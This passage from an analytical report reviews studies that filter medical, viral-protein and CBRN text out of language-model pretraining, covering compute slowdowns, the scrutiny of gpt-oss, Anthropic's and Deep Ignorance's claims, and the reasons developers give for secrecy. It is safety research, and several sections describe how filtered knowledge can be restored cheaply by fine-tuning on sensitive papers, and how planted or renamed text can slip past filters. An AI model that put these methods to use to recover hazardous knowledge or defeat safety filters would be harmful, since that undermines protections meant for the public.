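Rathi and Radford also trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods made the models equally worse at medicine, token filtering harmed their performance in biology less than document filtering did. Stricter thresholds made the models even worse at medicine, but also worse at everything else.

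### The 7,000-fold compute slowdown

For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report that removing medical tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold in medicine. Document filtering caused one of about 30-fold. To calculate these figures, they:

1. trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's loss on medical papers against the computation used to train it (loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better);
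2. measured the filtered model's loss on the same papers;
3. used the plot to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.

The slowdown is then:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, and dividing the model's 1.8 billion parameters by 84 gives about 22 million. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The same calculation for document filtering gives about 330 million.

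The smallest models in their main series had 61 million parameters, so the researchers may have had to extend the curve beyond the models they trained. If so, the exact figure of 7,000 depends on an assumption about the curve's shape. The advantage over document filtering would hold regardless, because a filtered model no better than the 61-million-parameter one would already have a slowdown of nearly 900-fold.

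Loss might exaggerate the effect of filtering, since both forms of token filtering keep the model from being trained to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models two medical exams, and the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, but scores outside biology and medicine did not fall.

They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers about ten times less common according to the main text, and up to twenty times less common according to a chart caption. Asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed "bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as causes, while the document-filtered model at least mentioned contaminated food.

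### The effect of model size

The slowdown grew with model size for both token and document filtering, as did the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in the GRAM experiments. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress in any subject comes mostly from learning general features of language, which it can learn from the text that filtering leaves in. A larger model has already learned those features, so more of its progress depends on specialist text, and removing that text sets it back more.

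The protein models followed the same pattern. Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test correlates a model's predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements, and a perfect ranking would score 1. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models, which were trained without any viral proteins. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

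The damage varied widely between viruses, so a developer worried about one particular virus could not rely on the average. Among the families with enough data to measure, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the damage to the largest model's predictions of viral sequences. In the mutation test, two other families showed almost no damage.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models do not show the trend. The tests measure each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, and the table gives the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Positive numbers mean the filtered model did worse.

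| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

The damage to medicine stayed about the same as the models became nine times as large. This contradicts Rathi and Radford less directly than it may seem to, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation as models improve, so even a constant gap in loss would appear as a growing compute slowdown. Glarou and Jaggi also trained token-filtered models, in which the damage to medicine grew from +2.39 at the smallest size to +3.04 at the largest. Part of the last increase may come from the filter, which hid 20% of tokens at the largest size and 15% at the others. Even so, in experiments by a different team, token filtering did roughly twice as much damage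 to medicine as document filtering, and it also did more damage to biology.

The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and filter, and Roland and colleagues did only one run at 2 billion parameters and above.

### Discarded data and missed documents

Glarou and Jaggi chose their threshold differently from Rathi and Radford. An open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, labelled 50,000 random documents. The researchers labelled 300 by hand to check it and found an F1 of 0.89. They then trained a simple document classifier, which had an F1 of 0.78. The threshold with the highest F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus, so they instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had discarded 20% of all tokens. This removed 99% of medical documents, but precision was 0.45, meaning more than half of the removed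 documents were not medical.

Filtering reduced performance in biology, as the table shows, and hardly at all elsewhere. The filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered ones on ordinary web pages that passed the filter, which is unsurprising because the filtered models had trained only on pages of that kind.

Maiwald and colleagues did not need a classifier or a threshold, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from and which hosts a virus infects. They compared four filters:

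| Proteins removed | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 0.113% |
| From virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi or other eukaryotes | 0.264% |
| From all viruses | 0.878% |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |

In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions. In *Deep Ignorance*, too, a narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a far broader one.

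Missed documents can matter more than wrongly discarded ones. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues deleted the labels from half of their training data, so the filter missed the unlabelled specialist text and removed only about half of the total. This achieved little, and the filtered models did as well on the targeted subjects as an unfiltered model trained with 85% as much computation.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown, when it began 40% of the way through pretraining instead of at the start. A developer who filters only the annealing data should therefore expect much less benefit than one who filters from the beginning.

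### The cost of undoing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues found that further training could restore almost all of the lost performance on viral proteins. This took at most about 80 US dollars of computing for their largest model. Restoring smaller models cost less, so the price might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The estimate excludes the cost of finding suitable data, but protein data is mostly public. The team also estimates that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already had the right text.

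Rathi and Radford found that undoing token removal took up to 13 times as much further training as undoing a leading unlearning method. This form of filtering could still be easy to undo, because 13 times a very small amount of training can be a small amount.

A filtered model can seem to recover on one test but not on another. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after further training on only about 100,000 tokens, compared with roughly 20 billion in pretraining. At the three smaller sizes, they also tested the filtered models on exam questions when they reached matching loss, and found them no better at medicine than before. At 521 million parameters, the gap on medical questions had gone from +1.37 to +1.54. The models had probably learned to imitate the style of medical papers without learning much medicine.

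A test that measures only loss can therefore make a filter look easier to undo than it is. This is less of a concern for the protein result, because the model also regained the ability to predict the effects of mutations.

### What the studies disclosed

The three studies centred on medicine or viral proteins answer most of the questions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts leave open:

| Item | Rathi and Radford | Maiwald and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
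|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | FineWeb-Edu | UniRef50, 2021 version | FineWeb-Edu |
| Labels | A sparse autoencoder for tokens; Claude Sonnet 4 for documents | Public databases of organisms and virus hosts | Qwen3-30B, on 50,000 documents |
| Classifier | F1 of 0.894 for tokens and 0.941 for documents | None | F1 of 0.78 for documents |
| Threshold rule | Highest F1 | Membership of a virus group | Highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of tokens |
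| Discarded fraction | 18% of documents flagged; 3% to 50% of tokens in the threshold comparison | 0.113% to 4.77% of sequences | 20% of tokens |
| Parameters | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 8 million to 3 billion | 113 million to 1.03 billion |
| Main result of filtering | Slowdown of 7,000-fold for tokens and 30-fold for documents | Selective damage that grows with size | Selective damage that stays about constant |
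| Released files | Code | No weights, filtered data or fine-tuning code | Code |

In their protein study, Maiwald and colleagues describe their filter fully, naming the database versions and giving the rules for each virus group, so another team could rebuild it closely. They withheld their models because the study's findings could help someone misuse similar ones. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld most of their blocklist.

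### Whether the results carry over to weapons knowledge

Some of these findings probably apply to weapons, because the training procedure handles a page about toxins in the same way as a page about arthritis. Removing either should remove much of what the model would have learned from it. The experiments also agree across very different material, from web pages about health to nuclear physics papers and protein sequences. Chen and colleagues also reduced WMDP scores by filtering out actual CBRN text.

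*Bergson* (2026) also provides some direct evidence for the token-level approach. It describes an open-source library that estimates how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's performance. In one demonstration, the developers further trained a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on biology text. Filtering tokens by their estimated contribution raised the loss on WMDP-Bio questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering tokens at random. This suggests that knowledge relevant to weapons, like medical knowledge, depends heavily on particular tokens, but it does not show that a classifier could find those tokens in a pretraining corpus.

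Medicine is nevertheless easier to filter than weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford separated medicine from neighbouring subjects and marked all of virology for removal. A weapons filter has to separate dangerous virology from legitimate virology, so their results on biology show little about how much legitimate virology it would remove. Casper and colleagues likewise regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

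Labels are also harder to obtain. Gemma has hundreds of features for medicine, but Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders for small models may not have suitable features for more difficult subjects. They found that training the token classifier on labels for whole documents or sentences worked only slightly worse, though someone must still decide which documents are dangerous.

Text containing weapons knowledge is also much rarer than medical text. Glarou and Jaggi could accept a precision of 45% because medical text makes up roughly a tenth of their corpus. If hazardous documents made up one in a thousand, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision below 1%. A developer would need a far more accurate classifier or have to discard much harmless text.

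The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Medicine is a very broad domain. Weapons knowledge is narrower but is still knowledge rather than a behaviour, so this comparison is only a weak reason to doubt that the results for medicine apply to weapons.

Model size may be the greatest uncertainty, since the larger gpt-oss model has about 65 times as many parameters as Rathi and Radford's largest. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. Casper and colleagues add that a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text. Maiwald and colleagues saw little sign of this in proteins. When they removed some virus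 families from the training data, their models did not readily make up the loss from the others. But textbooks can explain the principles behind a procedure, and protein sequences contain no comparable explanation of other proteins.

A filter on weapons instructions might cost more to undo than one on medical papers or viral sequences. Medical papers and viral sequences are plentiful and public, so an attacker can easily find material for further training. Detailed weapons instructions are presumably scarcer, and collecting them could cost far more than the computing.

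The broad findings are more likely than the numbers to apply to weapons. Token filtering will probably be more selective than document filtering there too, and low recall will probably be just as damaging. There is no comparable reason to expect a 7,000-fold slowdown or a repair cost of 80 dollars. Researchers could test how well the results transfer by training two models of the same size on the same corpus, one with medicine filtered out and the other with the subjects of WMDP-Bio filtered out, and comparing the effects of the two filters.

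## Which claims outsiders could check

In this table, "withheld" means that a team did not publish the item, for whatever reason. "Partly" means that the team published something useful but left out some details. The table omits replacement data because some methods, such as blanking out individual tokens, need none.

| Study | Sources | Target definition | Labels | Classifier | Threshold | Discarded fraction | Model size and tokens | Evaluation | Released files |
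|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | Partly | Partly | Withheld | Partly | Withheld | Withheld | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Chen and colleagues | Withheld | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Withheld | Withheld | Partly | Withheld |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Given | Partly | Given | Partly | Partly | Partly | Given | Given | Partly |
| Rathi and Radford | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Partly | Given | Given | Partly |
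| Maiwald and colleagues | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Withheld |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Partly |

Maiwald and colleagues needed no classifier or threshold, so "given" in those columns refers to their rules for choosing proteins from public databases.

Releasing more files does not always make a study easier to check. Maiwald and colleagues released no models, but anyone can rerun their filter and count what it removes. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, but outsiders cannot repeat their count of what the filter removed without the full blocklist.

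### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Outsiders can confirm that the division behind Chen and colleagues' 33% is correct, but they cannot check either of the accuracies used in it. Readers therefore could not tell if the team had scored a test wrongly or applied the wrong threshold.

Other teams can imitate the method on their own data. *Deep Ignorance* is the closest example, although its team and Anthropic's worked at the same time and neither was trying to reproduce the other's result. O'Brien, the paper's lead author, wrote in an online thread that both teams had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods. Their agreement makes it more believable that Anthropic's filter worked, but it doesn't help determine whether the true reduction was 20%, 33% or 45%, because the teams used different classifiers, corpora and models.

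O'Brien found these positive results hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones. The results may not conflict, because OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini did not isolate the effect of filtering.

A team without Anthropic's budget could imitate the general approach on a small scale. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The strong filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment, because those were the most likely to contain biology. Training one such model takes about one four-thousandth as much computation as training a *Deep Ignorance* model, or about four hours on a single H100 at the same efficiency. An experiment of this size can test whether a filtering method works at all, but the model is too small to confirm a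 figure for weapons knowledge.

### OpenAI's filtered gpt-oss

Anyone can test gpt-oss, but no result could contradict OpenAI's claim about the filter, which is only that it removed certain harmful data. If gpt-oss answered every WMDP question correctly, OpenAI might still have removed some hazardous documents and left enough others for the model to learn from. The downsampling of biology data or a gap in the original corpus might explain why the model failed, even if it got every question wrong. Comparing gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would settle the question, but OpenAI has not released such a model.

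#### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio tested gpt-oss-120b for OpenAI, in its ordinary form and in a version OpenAI fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology. Wallace and colleagues report results from four automated tests: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the Virology Capabilities Test and World-class Biology. On average, the fine-tuned version performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, with web browsing.

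SecureBio also gave the models long-form design tasks and tried to draw out dangerous answers by hand. OpenAI writes in its summary of the whole assessment that the fine-tuned gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". That judgement is less favourable to gpt-oss than the average from the four automated tests, perhaps because the longer tasks were harder for it.

The pathogen test covers the essential knowledge for working with particular pathogens, so it could in principle help evaluate a filter. But the fine-tuned version's scores are poor evidence of what gpt-oss learned in pretraining. OpenAI had trained that version to search the web and on several sets of biology questions, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. It could have regained some of the knowledge that the filter had removed, or looked it up.

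Comparing gpt-oss with o3 and R1 does not isolate the filter's effect either, because o3 may have had the same filter and DeepSeek trained R1 on different data by different methods. SecureBio's tests were suited to OpenAI's question of how dangerous gpt-oss could become, which can be answered without knowing the filter's effect.

#### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* that the filter probably did very little. He reasoned that a good filter should remove a lot of virology text, and a model trained without it should do much worse on the Virology Capabilities Test. But gpt-oss did not seem substantially worse than expected on any biology task, including that one. He put the chance that the filter had a big effect at about 40%.

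The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a complicated laboratory procedure. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, so the answers are probably not easy to find online. As in OpenAI's other troubleshooting tests, good reasoning may make up for missing knowledge. Scores that don't fall after filtering are therefore weaker evidence against the filter than Greenblatt suggests.

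Web access weakens the argument further. OpenAI says it ran a related SecureBio virology test with browsing enabled. It blocked certain websites and checked for cheating, but a model could presumably still read ordinary virology papers.

Greenblatt also noted that OpenAI seemed to have used the same filter on GPT-4o. If it also used that filter on o3 and o4-mini, their similar scores are no evidence of how well the filter works, though an old filter may well be weak.

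One person replied that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss so heavily for familiar tests that its scores overstated its ability. They said that on unusual or private tests it often fell below o4-mini and sometimes below much smaller Qwen models, and that it frequently made things up. Greenblatt agreed this was plausible but thought other open models had the same problem to some degree. OpenAI's figures give the reply some support. On a test of public facts about people, gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

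If the reply is right, the biology scores could have hidden some damage from the filter. But poor performance on unfamiliar tests in every subject is not evidence of a filter aimed at biology.

Someone with laboratory experience objected that written tests miss physical skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample. This is a good reason to doubt that such tests can predict the risk of an attack, but it matters less for judging the filter, which could only have removed written knowledge. In another reply, someone who studies data filtering said OpenAI had disclosed too little about its effort, its methods or the amount of data removed to support strong conclusions about effectiveness.

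Greenblatt's guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. An outsider could get better evidence by testing a dozen open-weight models, including gpt-oss, on virology, ordinary biology and unrelated subjects without web access. If gpt-oss did worse in virology than expected from its other scores, the filter would be one possible cause. If it did not, the filter probably had little or no effect on the knowledge tested.

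#### What METR reviewed

The evaluation organisation METR had access to unpublished material about gpt-oss, but nothing it lists concerns the filter. METR (2025) reports receiving an early draft of the companion paper, details of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. Its job was to judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, mainly about drawing out dangerous abilities and adding tests.

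METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for high biological and chemical capability, but did not share them. The review gives some outside support to OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments but none to the claim about pretraining data.

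#### Clues in the token embeddings

In *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, Lennart Finke tried to learn about the training data from gpt-oss's weights. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Many training methods steadily shrink these numbers unless the token keeps appearing in the text, so a very small embedding suggests that the token never appeared. Finke found about 936 such tokens, which were reserved markers and a few stray bytes, not ordinary words.

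Some of the largest embeddings for non-English text belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. Finke asked several OpenAI models to translate about 50 Chinese tokens, four times each. gpt-oss-120b translated ten correctly all four times, which suggests those ten appeared in its training text. In a separate comment, Finke argued that OpenAI would presumably have wanted to remove such phrases, so its pretraining filters have room for improvement.

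That is a fair inference about spam, but gpt-oss may not have learned the phrases from the websites themselves. The models were more likely to recognise phrases that appeared often on GitHub, a code-sharing site where some pages list phrases for moderators to block. A model could therefore learn a pornographic phrase from one of these lists. Embedding size was also an unreliable guide, because the models could not translate many of the tokens with large embeddings.

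Finke's method would be hard to apply to a CBRN filter. At best it can detect whether a token appeared anywhere in the training data, and the name of a dangerous virus appears in many news reports and textbooks that a developer would want to keep. To assess the filter, an outsider needs to know whether particular technical documents were in the training data too.

#### Testing a filtered model without a twin

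Outsiders have had more success with biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, from Scale Labs, introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests of how well a model predicts viral sequences, mutation effects and virulence. The researchers found that fine-tuning could, in some cases, quickly restore knowledge that filtering had excluded. They could also extract useful signals with linear probing, which trains a simple formula to read information from a model's internal activity. They concluded that current filtering may not be particularly effective.

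Such tests are useful even without an unfiltered twin if the developer says exactly which viruses it left out of the training data, because outsiders can then test the model on those. Outsiders could run similar tests on gpt-oss, but they would have to guess which knowledge OpenAI had tried to remove. If fine-tuning on virology papers quickly raised the model's scores, the filter's effect might have been easy to undo, or the filter might never have removed that material.

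### The *Deep Ignorance* results

The main claim of *Deep Ignorance*, that filtering lowered the models' scores on biology questions, is the easiest in this field to test directly. An outsider can download a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, run the published questions on both, and compare the answers. This checks the scores and the gap between them, but outsiders must still take the team's word that the two models differ only in their training data.

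#### Retraining the models

Retraining would remove most of that reliance. The $476,000 contract covered all of the project's pretraining runs. Judging from the released models, these included at least four runs of the main stage and eight of annealing, which together equal about 4.4 complete trainings. Training only one filtered model and one twin would take about 31,300 hours on H100 chips and cost about $94,000 at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour.

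Outsiders could run a much cheaper check because the team also released models from just before annealing. They could train the unfiltered one on the published annealing mix and see whether it reached about 43% on the harder set of questions. Annealing uses one-eleventh of the training tokens, so repeating it once would take about 1,400 chip-hours, or $4,300 at the same price. Several repeats with the data in a different order would also give a first estimate of how much scores vary between runs, which the team did not measure.

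Outsiders could not repeat the filtered runs so exactly, because they would have to build their own filter.

#### Recomputing the discarded fractions

The team's filtering code is public, but without the complete term list an outsider can only calculate a minimum for the share of documents removed. The full blocklist would also flag any document containing two of the 100 published terms. If such documents made up more than the reported 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, that figure would be wrong. They almost certainly make up far less, so this check could reveal only a very large error.

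O'Brien and colleagues also describe the rule slightly inconsistently. They usually say that two listed terms are enough to flag a document, but one sentence implies that it takes more than two. The difference could considerably change the fraction of documents discarded, and outsiders could check the code to see which threshold was used.

#### Repeating the fine-tuning attack

O'Brien and colleagues also claim that their filtered models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text. They tested each model with four separate attacks, each of which trained it on two passes through the sensitive WMDP papers. Two attacks updated all of the model's parameters, and two trained only a small set of added ones. An attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so a university group could easily afford to repeat one, though it would have to request access to the papers.

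Repeating the attack would test only this version of it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more knowledge, and that anyone able to run 100 training steps could almost certainly run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. An outsider could test whether the result depends on the papers used by running the attack with a different collection.

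Outsiders can also ask questions that the team did not. In the discussion of O'Brien's thread, one reader wondered whether a filtered model could work out hazardous information from general science when asked indirectly. Anyone can try this on the released models. But if the models failed to do it, that would not be very reassuring, because they are small and the team did not fine-tune them as chatbots.

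#### Later use of the models

The token-filtering experiment in *Bergson* shows that the released files are usable. The library's developers took the model with the strictest filter and trained it further on 130 million tokens, 85% from the sensitive WMDP papers and 15% from the *Deep Ignorance* annealing data.

This does not confirm the original result, because the developers compared versions of one filtered model and did not use the matching unfiltered model. They also report a change in loss, which readers cannot compare with the original accuracies. But they obtained the restricted papers and fine-tuned a released model on them, which is most of what is needed to repeat the team's attack.

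Maiwald and colleagues estimated that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100, but they calculated this without running the attack on those models, so their estimate is not a replication either. Running the published questions on the released filtered and unfiltered models would check the original scores better than either of these later uses.

### The experiments on stand-in subjects

Outsiders would have to retrain the models to check most claims from the 2026 experiments. The fractions of data that Maiwald and colleagues discarded are an exception, but without the model weights, outsiders could test the measured effects of that filtering only by training new models. On one set of laboratory measurements of viral mutations, the filtered model's correlation was 0.116 lower than the unfiltered model's. After further training on the missing viral data, it was 0.025 higher than the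 unfiltered model's, a difference small enough to be chance.

Glarou and Jaggi fixed the discarded fraction in advance at 20% of tokens, so it needs little checking. The numbers of medical documents removed and kept are worth checking, and both depend on labels from a language model.

Rathi and Radford measured their 7,000-fold slowdown on medical papers from PubMed, after removing unrelated tokens with the same labelling method they had used to build their filter. The test therefore concentrates on the kinds of words the filter targeted. This is reasonable if the labels are accurate, but the filter and the test may both overlook any medical terms the method misses. An outsider could check the result by measuring the loss again on whole papers, or on words that doctors had marked as medical. The team's medical exams are a partial safeguard because they do not depend on those labels.

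### The effects on one scale

Only Anthropic's experiment and *Deep Ignorance* report accuracies that fit the same formula. On the full WMDP-Bio test, the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter has this effect:

(52.79 − 39.91) ÷ (52.79 − 25) = 46%

| Study and filter | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, classifier at 0.939 | WMDP, parts not stated | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
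| O'Brien and colleagues, blocklist alone at both stages | Full WMDP-Bio | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, blocklist in pretraining, classifier at 0.0105 in annealing | Full WMDP-Bio | 52.79% | 41.16% | 42% |

gpt-oss has no row because OpenAI has published no score for an unfiltered twin. The experiments on stand-in subjects measure loss, compute slowdown or correlation, and nobody can convert these into a reduction above chance on WMDP.

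The gap between 33% and 46% may be partly chance, so the table doesn't show that O'Brien and colleagues had the better filter. If Anthropic's ±0.4 is a standard error and the only source of error in *Deep Ignorance* is the choice of questions, the 13-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points.

The baseline matters even more. The formula assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge would score 25%, but WMDP-Bio contains shortcuts. Three much larger models scored between 50% and 55% on it when they saw only the answer options and not the questions. A small model probably exploits fewer shortcuts, but it might still score a few points above 25% without knowing any virology. The comparison is very sensitive to those few points:

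| Assumed score without relevant knowledge | Anthropic's experiment | *Deep Ignorance*, blocklist alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 46% |
| 28% | 51% | 52% |
| 30% | 78% | 57% |

With a baseline of 28%, the two filters look equally effective, and with a baseline of 30%, Anthropic's looks better. Nobody knows the right baseline for either model, and it may differ between them. Anthropic's result changes so much with the baseline because its unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above 25%, compared with 27.8 points for the *Deep Ignorance* model.

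Another difference is that Anthropic's filter targeted all CBRN text, while O'Brien and colleagues targeted biology and tested only biology. If Anthropic's score included WMDP's chemistry or cybersecurity questions, a filter that worked well on biology could still lower the average score only modestly. Outsiders also can't compare how much text each filter removed to achieve its effect, because Anthropic did not publish the fraction it discarded.

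An outsider could use the *Deep Ignorance* snapshots to reduce one of these differences. They could find the point in training at which the unfiltered model scored about 34% on the full WMDP-Bio test, close to Anthropic's unfiltered model, and test the filtered model at the same point. If the reduction there were about a third, the gap between the published figures might come mostly from the difference in the models' strength.

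Properly ranking the two filters would require running both on the same corpus and training models of the same design on what each filter left. Anthropic could do this without releasing its classifier by filtering the public *Deep Ignorance* corpora and publishing the share removed and the resulting models' scores.

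## Why developers withhold detail, and how far the reasons go

Developers have four plausible reasons to keep the details of a CBRN filter private. The details could lead someone to dangerous documents, help someone write text that passes the filter, give rivals commercial information, or expose the developer to copyright claims. The last two explain why companies rarely list their data sources. Together, the four are good reasons to withhold the removed documents, the blocklist and the classifier, but weak reasons to withhold the fraction of data removed, the filter's error rates or a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

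OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have publicly explained why they disclose so little about their pretraining filters. Most of the evidence about their motives comes from other researchers and from broader disputes about training data.

### Leading people to dangerous documents

In the EleutherAI blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues explain that they could be "relatively transparent" because what they filtered was a proxy for dangerous knowledge and not unsafe in itself. They still withheld the set of removed documents "in an abundance of caution".

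Finding the hazardous documents in the public corpora would require searching about 410 million web pages. A list of what the classifier removed at a threshold of 0.5 would narrow the search to 3.9 million. An attacker could also use the listed documents to fine-tune a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that assembling such a collection could otherwise cost tens of thousands of dollars. A more precise filter would make the list more useful to an attacker.

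Releasing the classifier carries much the same risk, because anyone could run it on a public corpus and read the highest-scoring pages. A blocklist is a cruder search tool, but one written for real weapons might name a material that few people would think to look up. Labelled examples may be the most sensitive if experts have already picked out the dangerous ones.

The argument is weaker for a proxy subject. Someone able to fine-tune a model with 6.9 billion parameters could probably also train a rough classifier on published virology papers, so withholding the list delays such a person somewhat. It also prevents outsiders from measuring the filter's precision. The team could have reduced this problem by giving the list to researchers who applied for it, as Li and colleagues do with the sensitive papers behind WMDP.

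Summary numbers carry almost none of this risk. Knowing that a filter removed 2% of a corpus does not help anyone find the removed documents. Test scores for very narrow topics could show an attacker which dangerous subjects a model can still answer questions about, but an overall WMDP score would not.

### Helping people evade the filter

Developers may withhold a filter's rules because someone who knew them could write hazardous text that passes the filter and post it where developers' web crawlers will collect it. Someone with the full *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, for example, could use other names for the listed viruses and materials. This motive is inferred, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have given it for a pretraining filter.

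Few attackers would benefit from getting text past a pretraining filter. They must already have the dangerous knowledge, then wait months for a new model and hope that it learns from a handful of pages. Pasting the text into a prompt or fine-tuning an open-weight model would be much quicker. Evasion is a more serious problem for classifiers that monitor conversations, because a user can rephrase a request and see the result immediately.

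A government could plant text on a much larger scale. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, cites evidence that Western models censor themselves when prompted in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the available text. That text did not have to get past a weapons filter, but the example shows that a powerful actor can affect models it does not control. A developer worried about planted text could withhold the term list and the classifier and still publish the classifier's error rates.

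### Competition and copyright

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this kind of research but avoid revealing details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). The EleutherAI blog post gives the same explanation. Both accounts come from outside those companies, from an organisation that publishes its own data.

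Elon Musk's company xAI has stated the competitive motive directly, though for training data in general. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. In a later motion, quoted by Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap". Its appeal brief adds that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

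Competition is a credible reason to withhold a list of sources and their proportions, because a rival that learned which archive had improved a model could license the same archive. It is also a good reason to withhold the filters that select high-quality text, since those make a model more capable. The reason is weaker for a CBRN filter, which makes a model less capable in certain subjects, so a rival that copied it would mainly gain a safer model. The choice of replacement text is a partial exception, since any developer could use a good way to preserve a model's knowledge of ordinary biology after filtering.

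A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend enforcement of the law against xAI. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, PPC Land (2026) reports, but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. This was an early ruling on one company's arguments, and it does not decide whether a CBRN filter can be a trade secret. But a developer that claims its filter is a trade secret should be able to say what is unusual about it.

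Kyle O'Brien, commenting on gpt-oss, called OpenAI's lack of detail understandable but expected that a company could share far more "without divulging trade secrets". O'Brien has not seen OpenAI's filter, but *Deep Ignorance* describes an effective filter built from a word list and a small public language model. If OpenAI's filter works similarly, describing its general design would reveal little.

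Copyright gives developers a stronger reason to withhold their data sources than to withhold details of the filter. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel asked legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set. The New York Times was already suing OpenAI for infringement, so it is reasonable to infer that the risk of further claims is part of the reason for OpenAI's position.

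A list of removed documents could also invite copyright claims, because it would show that the developer had copied those works, even if no model was trained on them. Labelled examples taken from journals raise the same problem. Thresholds, error rates and discarded fractions do not, because they don't identify anyone's work.

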